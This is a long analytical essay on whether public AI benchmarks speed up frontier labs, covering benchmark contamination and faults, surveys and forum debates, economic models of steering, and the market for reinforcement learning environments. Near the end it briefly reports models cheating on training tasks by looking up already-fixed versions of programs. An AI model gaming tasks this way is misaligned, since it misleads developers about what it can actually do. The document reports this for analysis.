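# Would AI developers pursue the same abilities without public benchmarks?

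## Benchmarks, internal evaluations and the worry about acceleration

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring how well an AI system performs them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, and companies quote the scores when they release new ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a typical benchmark, which tests programming. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each of which began as a request to fix or change something in an open-source Python project. The model gets the request and the code as it was before a programmer resolved the request, and has to write the change itself. Software tests that the model cannot see then run on the new code. The model solves a problem if its code passes every test, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

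Anyone can look up a public benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified and see how models do on it. AI developers also have internal evaluations, which are tests that a company builds or buys for its own use and need not disclose. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as an input to an AI system plus some logic for grading the output, which covers both kinds of test. People who worry about the speed of AI progress disagree about whether one more public benchmark changes what developers do when they also have internal evaluations. The dispute mostly concerns the frontier labs, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the best current level.

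In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) calls the typical benchmark a grab-bag of tasks and points out that most scores have no natural units. A rise from 40% to 50% may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 70% to 80%.

### How developers use tests

A developer needs tests long before it has a product to sell. Its researchers try out training recipes, which are mixtures of data and training settings, on small models and compare the scores before they spend money on a large one. During the large run, they save copies of the model at intervals and test several to choose the best, which is not always the last. Later changes can also make a model worse at some tasks. For example, a model that has learned to write better code may have become worse at following instructions. Teams catch such regressions by running old tests again. Anthropic advises teams to aim for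 a pass rate of nearly 100% on regression tests, so that any drop points to a fault, and to choose tests of new abilities that have a low pass rate at first. Once an agent passes most of the tasks in a test of new abilities, those tasks can join the regression tests.

OpenAI reports results on both external and internal benchmarks when it releases each new model, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Only the announcement requires a test that outsiders recognise. A good private test is enough for choosing training recipes, picking a saved copy of the model and catching regressions.

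Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a model or its training and keeping the changes that raise a chosen score. *Evals for taste*, a session at Anthropic's developer conference, gives a small example in which the builders of a slide-making agent turned real user projects into tasks they could replay and wrote rubrics for grading the results. Within six hours of any change of model, they had new figures for quality, cost, speed and errors, and could decide whether to keep the change.

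A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to over 80% on SWE-bench Verified in a single year, but OpenAI reports that progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. Faults in the test partly explain the slowdown. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found material faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that was not in the request. That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500, so a model that solved every other problem and none of those would score roughly 84%, only about three points above the best score.

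The same benchmark also had a contamination problem, meaning that test tasks or their answers appeared in models' training data. When OpenAI gave its own GPT-5.2 a fragment of one problem's description, the model reproduced the human programmer's fix, including the new condition in the code. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only the problem's identifier. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same.

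A common defence against contamination is a held-out test set, a group of tasks that a benchmark's makers keep from developers so that no model can train on them. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, has 1,865 tasks across public, held-out and commercial collections of code, according to the software company Tessl. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on comparable secret ones, contamination is a likely reason. Secrecy protects the score, but it doesn't stop a developer from pursuing the ability by training on similar tasks. Nor does it fix faulty tasks. Scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement, but withdrew its recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were faulty.

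### The worry, and a survey about it

Some supporters of benchmarks want them to direct research. Konwinski (2024), in *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*, argued that a good benchmark tests a skill AI still lacks, so that current models fail it badly and developers put their effort there. History offers some support for the idea that benchmarks can do this. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), public scores have both slowed the field and sped it up. On a 1987 speech recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, the leading AI methods could not beat crude statistical ones, and this result helped bring on a long funding shortage. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and the deep learning boom followed.

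The second possibility gives anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast a reason to hesitate before publishing a test. Ajeya Cotra faced that choice in 2023, when she was a senior programme officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. She was about to fund benchmarks for agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Cotra expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, because new measurements might attract investment by revealing commercial uses, or help researchers improve model designs and training methods more quickly. She still thought the benefits were larger. Good measurements could convince people that very capable AI was close, if it was, and would make it possible to tie precautions to what models can do.

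Before going ahead she asked others, because she wanted to avoid what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a risky step alone, the step tends to fall to whoever is most optimistic about it, even if most of the others think it a mistake. Cotra sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. Thirty replied. Asked whether the funding would be good or bad on the whole, leaving aside other uses of the money, they answered:

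| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Respondents were less comfortable in their first reactions than in their verdicts. Sixteen had a favourable instinct about the plan, and 11 felt torn. Nate Soares, who answered "No idea", saw a good chance that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and doubted that anyone had a workable plan for when a test showed dangerous abilities. Oliver Habryka leaned positive on the condition that training runs stayed small. He would accept runs costing under a million dollars or so, but a $5 million run to train language models on a wide range of games seemed bad to him.

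A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that an independent party should have run the survey, because Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, had picked the recipients herself, and had told them at the outset that she wanted to launch the programme. The replies were also not anonymous. These are fair points, and the survey results cannot resolve them. The 17 people who did not reply could not have overturned the majority, though, since even if all of them had been opposed, 25 of 47 would still have been in favour.

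A larger limitation than bias is that the survey asked about net value, so it does not measure how much acceleration a benchmark causes. A respondent could tick "Positive" while expecting no acceleration, or while expecting considerable acceleration that would be outweighed by the benefits. Cotra herself was in favour while expecting some acceleration. The draft that respondents judged also combined the benchmark programme with a second one, for other studies of what language models can do in the world, so some respondents may have supported the package without supporting both parts.

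Cotra (2023) announced both programmes that November in *Two New Requests for Proposals*. In the call for benchmarks, Open Philanthropy acknowledged a "plausible argument" that benchmarks would speed up dangerous AI, and judged the risks real but smaller than the benefits. A slide presentation for applicants, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, mentioned that in some cases the makers could reduce the risk by not releasing the benchmark. The programme had given out $25 million when it closed in July 2024. Open Philanthropy later reported that government institutes in Britain and the United States had used several of the resulting benchmarks to test frontier models before release, one of the uses its staff had hoped for.

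### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano had publicly defended a similar bet earlier in 2023. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team was then testing language model agents and has since become the separate organisation METR. (He is married to Cotra and was one of her respondents, so the two opinions are not wholly independent.) Christiano argued that the team should publish more about what models can and cannot do, including the tasks and results. He accepted that this could speed up progress, either because people who had underrated the models would invest more or because researchers would see more clearly what to fix. He put the benefits at five to ten times the harms, which he called a wild guess.

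Christiano thought the harm would be small partly because people who build language models already have a good feel for their strengths and weaknesses, so published results mainly inform outsiders, including policymakers. He also thought that recent progress had come mostly from larger models and more efficient training, neither of which requires a detailed map of what the models can do. That left investment as the main route to acceleration, and he expected some of its effect to reverse, because early investment uses up easy improvements and leaves fewer for later. He guessed that if better agents brought progress forward by one day now, slower progress later would recover about half a day, though he could see the case for anything from none to 0.9 of a day. He also guessed that a day is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, since more people will then be working on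 the risks with better material to study, and on those figures the loss and the gain cancel out. The argument doesn't rest on any measurement of acceleration, and Christiano presented the post as an outline of his view rather than a complete case for it.

One commenter on the post thought the first thing to ask was what people would have tried anyway. The commenter considered a careful test an easy case if others were about to build the thing regardless, but a hard one if the test led them to build it sooner. Another commenter feared that labs would compete for the best result on the centre's evaluation to show that they had the most capable model, and proposed publishing only the best performance on each task across all models, without naming the model. A member of the evaluations team replied that the team had published the number of agents that completed each task, which also makes it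 harder to rank the models.

### "Not bottlenecked on benchmarks"

Charlie Steiner, a writer on AI alignment, put the worry more bluntly on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. He asked why benchmarks of AI capabilities count as safety work. Knowing how well models do at machine-learning tasks was of little use to him, but it seemed very useful to someone building an AI to do machine-learning research, who would learn from the benchmark where to improve. His question was about benchmarks for programming and research. He saw why tests for help with biological weapons count as safety work, because a company that uses such a test to improve its product makes the product safer.

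One commenter replied that governments need thresholds, because a rule that restricts AI beyond a certain level of ability requires some way to tell when a model has reached it. Politicians who doubt that AI will matter much may accept such a rule, since it takes effect only if they turn out to be wrong. Another commenter, guessing at what benchmark makers think, suggested why public benchmarks might not accelerate AI development much. The labs may already have all kinds of internal benchmarks and need no outside help, while the public cannot see their progress on them. An open benchmark would then inform everyone else without giving the labs much advantage. The full argument needs further premises, such as that private tests cover the same abilities and that paying customers would demand those abilities anyway.

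A pseudonymous commenter, throwaway 2025, was more definite. The commenter wrote that capabilities are "not bottlenecked on benchmarks", meaning that a shortage of tests isn't holding developers back, and that more benchmarks are "extremely unlikely" to make a significant difference to progress. The commenter gave no evidence for the claim about bottlenecks, and conceded that building capability benchmarks is probably not the most effective safety work a person could do.

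Others in the thread were less sure that the labs gain nothing. One participant observed that a benchmark good enough to persuade sceptics that AI is powerful may also persuade them to fund it. This objection does not dispute the point about internal tests, but an internal score that nobody outside has seen cannot win over an investor. In a separate discussion, a commenter went further and called work on benchmarks a core method of increasing capabilities for more than a decade.

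The question came up again in February 2026, when Guthmann asked the Effective Altruism Forum whether benchmarking AI capabilities does more good than harm in expectation (*Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*). Guthmann listed better forecasts and timely warnings among the benefits and faster AI development among the harms. Michael Dickens called acceleration "the biggest con by far" and named two mechanisms much like Cotra's: visible progress attracts investment, and the tests help companies learn how to build stronger systems. Nick Laing expected benchmarks to speed up development slightly, through investment, better measuring tools, and competition, since a benchmark gives developers clear targets and a top place to compete for.

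Both men also doubted the benefits. Dickens could not think of a benchmark result that had made people with power change course, and Laing thought that only an obvious leap in ability or an accident that affected the general public would cause alarm. Laing's verdict was "probably negative". He and Cotra agree that benchmarks accelerate AI development somewhat, but disagree about whether the benefits outweigh that.

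## What it means for a benchmark to make a difference

Cotra and Laing both expect benchmarks to bring AI progress forward. Testing this claim requires comparing what happened after a benchmark came out with what would have happened without it. The difference is the benchmark's counterfactual impact, which varies with the ability and the developer. A new chemistry test might greatly affect a small company that has never tested its models on chemistry, but have no effect on a frontier lab that has done so for years.

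The comparison removes one benchmark and leaves everything else free to develop, so other people may still publish similar tests. The effect of one more benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the effect of all of them together. A developer that uses ten similar public tests could lose any one of them with little effect, but it might struggle if it lost all ten. Commenters who say that labs are not short of benchmarks are talking about the effect of adding another one.

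Nobody can observe what would have happened without the benchmark. According to Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, outsiders also see only a model's scores, not its true ability, and do not know how a developer divides its research budget. Claims about impact therefore rest on indirect evidence, and it helps to specify what that evidence is meant to show.

### Scores, abilities, dates and effort

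A benchmark might lead a developer to raise its score, improve the underlying ability, develop that ability sooner, or put less effort into its other work. Any of these can happen without the others.

A model's benchmark score can rise without its ability improving. Truong, Wang and colleagues report in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that in 2023 GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the old ones. In an economic model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a company can invest separately in genuine quality and in optimising for the benchmark. People who worry about acceleration have little reason to object to spending that only raises scores.

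It is hard to tell whether a benchmark has made a model better at something or only made it better sooner. Suppose a lab's model would have reached some level of programming skill in December, and a benchmark helps it get there in October. In November the model is better than it would have been, but by January there may be no difference, in which case the benchmark only sped up progress by two months. The difference lasts only if the lab would never have pursued the ability without the benchmark, or if the head start leads to further gains.

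Some of the time gained may also be lost later. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) guessed that half of each day gained on agents would be lost this way. He pointed out that this cannot be true of all progress at once, because if everything speeds up by a day, the end point arrives exactly a day sooner. He expected the loss mainly in areas with little investment, because spending there can still grow quickly. Agents were such an area in 2023, but labs invest far more in them now, so by his reasoning less of the time gained would be lost.

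Steering is a change in which abilities a developer works on, or in how much effort each gets. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, analyse it with a theory that economists developed for employees whose employer can measure only part of the job. The designer of a benchmark gives each test item a weight, and the lab decides how much effort to put into activities such as pretraining or reinforcement learning. Let *v* be the list of weights, let *A* record how far each activity raises each item, and let *C* record what effort costs. Costs rise with the square of effort. The lab's best choice of effort is then

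*a* = *C*⁻¹*A*ᵀ*v*

The lab puts its effort into the heavily weighted items it can improve with little work. If every weight is zero, the lab makes no effort, because in this model it cares only about its score. The model leaves out any other reasons developers might have to want the ability.

If *u* is the list of weights that paying users put on the same items, the lab's best choice becomes *C*⁻¹*A*ᵀ(*u* + *v*), and the benchmark still accounts for *C*⁻¹*A*ᵀ*v* of it, however large *u* is. Strong user demand makes the benchmark a smaller share of the lab's reasons, but does not by itself reduce the effort that the benchmark adds. The benchmark adds less effort only if the score matters little to the lab, or if the cost of extra effort rises more steeply than in this simple model.

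A developer with a fixed number of researchers and chips can only put more effort into one ability by taking it from another. So a benchmark may speed up progress on the ability it tests and slow it on others, with no clear effect on AI progress as a whole.

### Four accounts from a comment thread

People who argue about benchmarks often have different mechanisms in mind. A LessWrong commenter listed four, using questions about quantum physics as an example. The comment was on *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a post about errors in a well-known set of very hard academic questions.

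- Training on the questions makes the model smarter in general.
- Training on them teaches the model quantum trivia and nothing deeper.
- Training on them teaches only trivia, but the benchmark helps researchers find out by trial and error which algorithms work best. The commenter calls this "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks.
- Models simply memorise public questions, so the scores are no use for trial and error either.

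These accounts imply different effects of publishing a benchmark. If training on the questions makes models smarter, publishing them helps even a developer that never looks at its score. If the gain comes from trial and error, a developer with a good private test already has most of that gain. If models only learn trivia or memorise answers, publication raises scores and changes little else. Different accounts can be true of different benchmarks, or of the same benchmark at different times, since models memorise more answers after the questions have been public for a while.

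All four accounts are about training and research. They leave out the investors, customers and journalists who see the score.

### Information and publicity

The information effect of a benchmark is any change that happens because a developer learns how good its model is and where it fails. The publicity effect is any change that happens because other people see the score and reward it. If the benchmark's makers sent the results only to the developer, any change in what the developer did would be an information effect. If the developer already knew its results exactly and the makers then published them, any change would be a publicity effect.

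The worries people raise can be sorted this way. Of the two mechanisms in Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, faster research is an information effect and new investment is a publicity effect. The race for first place, which Laing added in the discussion Guthmann started, is also a publicity effect. New investment counts as publicity, even though investors learn something from a leaderboard, because the developer's behaviour changes through the investor's money.

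Developers can use internal evaluations to get the information a public benchmark provides, but not the publicity. Internal tests are therefore only part of the case that developers would pursue the same abilities without public benchmarks.

### How much one more test can teach a lab

A lab with good private tests learns little from another public one. Statisticians measure how informative a test is by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. If several tests have independent errors, their precisions add up, and the remaining uncertainty is one divided by the total, so another test reduces it only slightly when the total is already high.

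Suppose a developer wants to know how weak its model is at some task. Its background knowledge has a precision of 1, its internal suite 8, and a new public benchmark 1. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Developer | Uncertainty before the benchmark | Uncertainty after it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the internal suite | 1/9 | 1/10 | 1/90 |
| Without it | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

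The same benchmark reduces uncertainty 45 times as much for the developer that has no internal suite.

By the same arithmetic, removing one benchmark can have a much smaller effect than removing all of them. If a developer has no internal suite and relies on ten public tests, each with a precision of 1, removing one test raises its uncertainty from 1/11 to 1/10, an increase of 1/110. Removing all ten raises it to 1, an increase of 10/11, which is a hundred times as large.

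All of this assumes that the tests have independent errors, which is false if the lab built its internal suite by copying public tests. Suppose the suite has eight tests with a precision of 1 each, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Their combined precision is then about 1.8 instead of 8. A new public benchmark with the same shared errors would reduce the lab's uncertainty by about 0.003, a quarter of the 1/90 in the table. A benchmark built differently, with independent errors, would reduce it by about 0.095, almost nine times the 1/90, so a lab that copies public tests has more to gain from an original benchmark than a lab whose tests have independent errors.

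Outsiders cannot easily check which case a lab is in. Baack et al. (2026) note that the benchmarks companies highlight when they release a model are unlikely to reflect their full internal test suites.

Precision also has to be judged separately for each ability. A lab may have excellent tests of programming but none of negotiation, which puts it in the bottom row of the table for negotiation. Knowing about a weakness also does not fix it. In Charlie Steiner's LessWrong thread on capability benchmarks, a participant recalled a benchmark maker's argument that a test whose tasks cover only a small part of a field can be good for measuring an ability but of limited use for training it.

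### What exactly is public

A benchmark can be partly public and partly secret. Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method of combining results into one score. The design is an account of what the benchmark is meant to measure, with evidence that it does so. For questions about impact, the scores that models get and the test's existence also matter.

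Four of the benchmarks that Truong and colleagues examined show how the parts can be combined:

| Benchmark | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, from Stanford University | Public, including prompts, outputs and scoring | Documented in detail |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers | Users keep supplying new prompts; the scoring rule is public | Open ranking method |
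| Face Recognition Vendor Test, from the US standards institute NIST | Secret, often even after the evaluation | Published protocols, few details of the tasks |
| SEAL, from the data company Scale AI | Secret | Broad categories public, details secret |

All four publish scores, so all four can have a publicity effect, including the two with secret tasks.

Each part of a benchmark gives a developer something different. A developer that has the tasks can train on them or run the test privately as often as it likes. If it has only the design, it still knows which ability is being tested and can write similar tasks. The scores let the developer and everyone else see how it compares with its rivals. Even knowing that a test exists can matter, because a developer that expects a government to test for some ability may start measuring it in advance.

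Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content secret but its design public, because secrecy prevents contamination and openness lets outsiders judge the test's quality. That may be the right way to address worries about trust, but it does less to address acceleration, since developers can still train on similar tasks. The content is also hard to keep secret, because benchmark makers who test a commercial model through its programming interface send every question to the company that runs it, and the company may store them.

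### Would somebody else have published it?

A benchmark has less impact if somebody else was about to publish one much like it. If a near-equivalent would have appeared four months later, the benchmark gives developers a target at most four months sooner. They may achieve the ability sooner by less than that, because they have other reasons to work on it and need time to respond to any target.

This is known as replaceability, an idea familiar from career advice. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon seems to save 100 lives, but someone else would probably have taken the job, so the true impact is smaller. The careers organisation published the article mainly to warn against overusing this argument. Replaceability shows that an impact is smaller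 than it looks but not how much smaller, so a large harm may still be large after accounting for it.

The article's reasons for caution apply to benchmarks too. An employer may find no substitute for a skilled candidate, and similarly an expensive benchmark may have no near-equivalent in development. A substitute may also do the job less well, just as a later benchmark might be noisier or attract less notice. Someone who loses out on a job can do something else, and a team that sees others publish its idea may build a test of another ability, which would have its own effects.

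Uncertainty about when the substitute would have appeared can matter more than the most likely date. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a near-equivalent would have appeared within four months, and a 25% chance that none would have appeared for two years. The benchmark then brings the target forward by up to nine months on average, more than double the four months in the most likely case.

Christiano described chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its intermediate steps before it answers, as a highly replaceable idea. Several people found it independently within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. It did not spread widely at first, because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. Similarly, an obscure benchmark may give a lab the same information as a famous one,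 but it cannot provide the same publicity.

Replaceability reduces a benchmark's benefits as well as its harms. If another group would have published the same test four months later, publishing it first gives policymakers their warning only four months sooner. A replaceable benchmark may therefore matter less than it seems to, but that doesn't make publishing it a good idea.

### Three thought experiments

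If someone publishes an exact copy of a test that a lab already uses in private, the lab learns nothing, because the copy has the same errors as the original. The publication can affect the lab only through publicity or through other developers. The effect of publicity could be considerable, because customers can now see a weakness that the lab had known about for a year and had been content to leave alone. Developers that had no such test learn from it, and one of them may become a stronger competitor.

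A developer facing a secret test with published scores, roughly like NIST's face recognition test, cannot train on the tasks or look at its individual failures, so it learns how good its model is but not much about where it fails. The published scores bring as much publicity as an open test would. Whether the test steers the developer depends on how well the developer can guess what is in it. Truong and colleagues describe an economics result by Ederer, Holden and Meyer that people who do not know how an evaluator will weigh several measures spread their effort across all of them. Hiding the weights beats the best open scheme under certain conditions, for example when the people dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the evaluator does. By analogy, a secret test might push a developer towards the ability in general and away from tricks that suit particular questions.

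Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which six developers compete on 13 benchmarks. Each developer starts with a rough guess, based on a benchmark's stated scope, about what the benchmark rewards, and revises the guess whenever its score differs from what it expected. They then made every benchmark secret while still publishing scores, and measured the gap between a model's score and how well the model served the users whose needs matched the test. In the runs where developers followed fixed rules, changes in the scoring alone produced 93% to 96% of the change in the gap. On 11 of the 13 benchmarks, secrecy had no detectable effect on what the models could do.

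That fits the idea that hiding the tasks mostly affects the score. But the simulated developers have no internal evaluations, and their scores are public whether or not the tasks are secret, so the simulation does not show what would happen without a benchmark. Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards.

The last case is a famous leaderboard that measures nothing useful. It gives developers no information or misleads them, but customers and investors still reward a high rank. Developers then work to raise their scores, which improves nothing that anyone needs and takes effort away from other abilities. Those abilities arrive later, a delay that people who want AI to slow down have some reason to welcome.

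Humanity's Last Exam, the question set behind the LessWrong comment, is a partial parallel. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, called it the most prominent test of PhD-level research. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, the company reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, did its own check of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated expert disagreement at about 18%.

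FutureHouse blamed the errors on how the exam's makers collected questions. Writers had to show that leading models got a question wrong, but reviewers did not have to verify the reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. A question with a wrong official answer passes the first check easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. The exam became a prominent target anyway. The parallel is only partial because most of the answers survived both reviews, so a higher score still reflects some real knowledge. One commenter doubted that the errors would slow progress much, because somebody else would make another benchmark.

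### The argument in four premises

The reply that developers "would do it anyway" is about one ability, one developer already working at the frontier, and one more public benchmark.

1. Developers can already measure the ability privately.
2. Users, revenue or their own needs already make them want it.
3. A public score adds no strong further motive.
4. Effects through other developers are small.

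The benchmark therefore makes little difference to how good the developer becomes at the task or how soon, and the developer would have pursued the ability without it.

The information effect is small because the developer measures the ability privately, and the publicity effect is small because the score is a weak motive. The last premise rules out an indirect effect through competitors. Existing demand supports the claim that the developer would have pursued the ability anyway. Any of these premises can fail while the others hold, and the argument then supports a weaker conclusion.

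If developers cannot yet measure the ability in private, they may learn a lot from the benchmark. But if they already want the ability, they have a reason to build or buy a test themselves. If that would take three months, the benchmark saves them three months of working without a test. It is then still true that they would have pursued the ability without the benchmark, but later. The delay could be long for an ability that is expensive to test, such as work that takes a human expert several weeks.

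If neither customers nor the lab itself wants an ability, the lab would not have pursued it without a benchmark. Yet the benchmark may still change very little, because a lab that also gains nothing from a public score will ignore the ability with or without a test. The incentive to score well therefore matters most in this situation. If it is strong, the benchmark may be the only reason anyone works on the ability, as in the model by Haupt and colleagues. A good result might also reveal a use that nobody had thought of, and so create the missing demand.

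If a public score strongly motivates a lab, we can still claim only that the lab learns little from the benchmark itself. This narrower claim is useful because it means the risk comes from the published ranking rather than the questions. The benchmark's makers could release the tasks without a leaderboard, although anyone with the tasks could test the models and publish their own ranking. A strong motive to score well may also raise scores without improving abilities much, so evidence that developers chase a benchmark does not by itself show that it accelerates AI.

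Even if a benchmark has no direct effect on the leading lab, it may have large effects through other developers, so a conclusion that it makes no difference could hold for the lab considered alone but not for the field. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model developers that divide their investment among several abilities. Each tries to win comparisons with its rivals' models while limiting the cost of its investment, so the value of a small improvement depends on how close the rivals are. With the logistic curve that such rankings commonly use, a small gain in ability adds most to the chance of winning when two models are level. When one model is three units ahead and already wins about 95% of the time, the same gain adds less than a fifth as much. A public benchmark that helps a weaker developer catch up could therefore give the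 leader a new reason to work on an ability it had neglected.

Raman and colleagues analyzed data from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and the model marketplace OpenRouter. They found that developers improved more in categories where they were behind their competitors, while keeping their particular strengths. This pattern could arise because developers respond to one another, or because catching up is easier than leading. Some of this rivalry would exist without public benchmarks, since customers compare models even when nobody publishes a ranking.

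## Whether internal test suites can replace public benchmarks

The argument's first premise is that developers can already measure an ability in private. Labs have disclosed only some details of this work, and interviewers and reporters have learned a little more, but outsiders have to infer the rest.

### What labs measure in private

In 2026, Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR unusually close access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data that Anthropic offered, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. By its own disclosure, then, Anthropic measures its models long before customers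 see them.

How Anthropic uses the measurements is only partly known. In pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, a lab can fit a trend to the scores of small models, predict the score of a large one, and investigate if the large model falls short. Anthropic's forecasts suggest that it does something like this, but that is an inference. Anthropic may also use private tests to choose among the saved copies of a model, but this is an inference too, since METR's list does not mention that step.

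In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. Barber and Denain, writing for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at frontier labs, younger AI labs and startups that sell training tasks. Several wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, because it learns nothing from a task it always fails. Once it solves a task about 70% of the time, the developer may replace the task with a harder one. A lab that follows this advice has to keep measuring its model on the tasks it trains on. Those scores overstate the model's ability, so the lab presumably also keeps similar tasks out of training to find out what the model has learned.

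Labs disclose more when they release a model. According to Mowshowitz, the system card (technical document) that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well their models handle real internal work. Google's appear in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these figures with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from public benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

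Naam concludes that the public charts exaggerate what AI can do. The comparison also supports the first premise, because it means two frontier labs have a measure based on their own work and would have gotten a very different result from public tests.

None of this lets an outsider judge whether a lab's private tests are good. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that competitors could learn from its internal data, which counts against the view that every frontier lab already knows all it needs to. The redactions may have covered much more than test results, though, so they do not show that the tests alone would help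 a competitor much.

### Buying tests by the task

A lab that lacks a test can buy one, usually as part of a reinforcement learning environment. The environment is a simulation in which a model can click, type or run code. It might be a copy of Excel, Airbnb's website or the Bloomberg terminal that financial analysts use. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the model must make a table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks.

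The same task can train a model or test it. In training, the score is used to update the model's parameters, while in a test the lab only records it. A lab can also save the model's successful attempts and use them as worked examples in later training. An employee of one startup estimated that customers asked for training material 10 to 20 times as often as benchmarks. Labs may still have enough private tests, since a lab that buys 1,000 spreadsheet tasks can train on 900 and keep 100 for testing.

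Very easy and very hard tasks are of little use for training models or comparing them. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the variance of its results is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half and zero when the model always fails or always succeeds. Without variation, training has no successes to compare with failures. A test made of such tasks also fails to separate models, since they all score zero or all score full marks. Training can still work with quite low success rates, because a model that solves a task 3% of the time has a chance of 1 − 0.97⁶⁴, or about 86%, of solving it at least once in 64 attempts.

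Barber and Denain's interviewees, and the press reports they cite, give these prices:

| What the lab buys | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with a vendor | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

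A private suite of 500 tasks, as many as in SWE-bench Verified, would therefore cost between $100,000 and $1 million at the usual price per task. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Even a $1 million suite would cost less than 0.01% of that.

Total spending on environments is harder to establish. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments during the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts the company's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and rising quickly. The first figure comes from a press report of a plan and the second is an investor's estimate, so neither establishes what Anthropic spent in 2026. Investors do expect the market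 to be large. Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* reported that Fleet, a two-year-old seller of environments, had reached a valuation of $750 million.

Labs also make environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. When a lab buys environments without paying for exclusive use, the vendor can sell the same tasks to its competitors, so several labs may work towards the same unpublished target.

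Paying for tasks does not guarantee that they are good. A researcher at one lab complained to Barber and Denain that many vendors sell buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. Models also cheat, for instance by looking up a later version of a program in which a human has already fixed the bug. Vendors told the interviewers that they could easily find experts but struggled to manage them and check their work. Barber and Denain call creating tasks and environments a key bottleneck in improving models. This conflicts with the LessWrong commenter's claim that capabilities are not bottlenecked on benchmarks, at least where a benchmark consists of tasks that a lab could also train on.

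Some public benchmarks come in that form. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of work in professional services, released all 480 tasks with their files, scoring rubrics and reference solutions, and the software for running agents on them. The best of the eight agents it tested scored 24.0%, so many of the tasks were probably at a useful difficulty for training.

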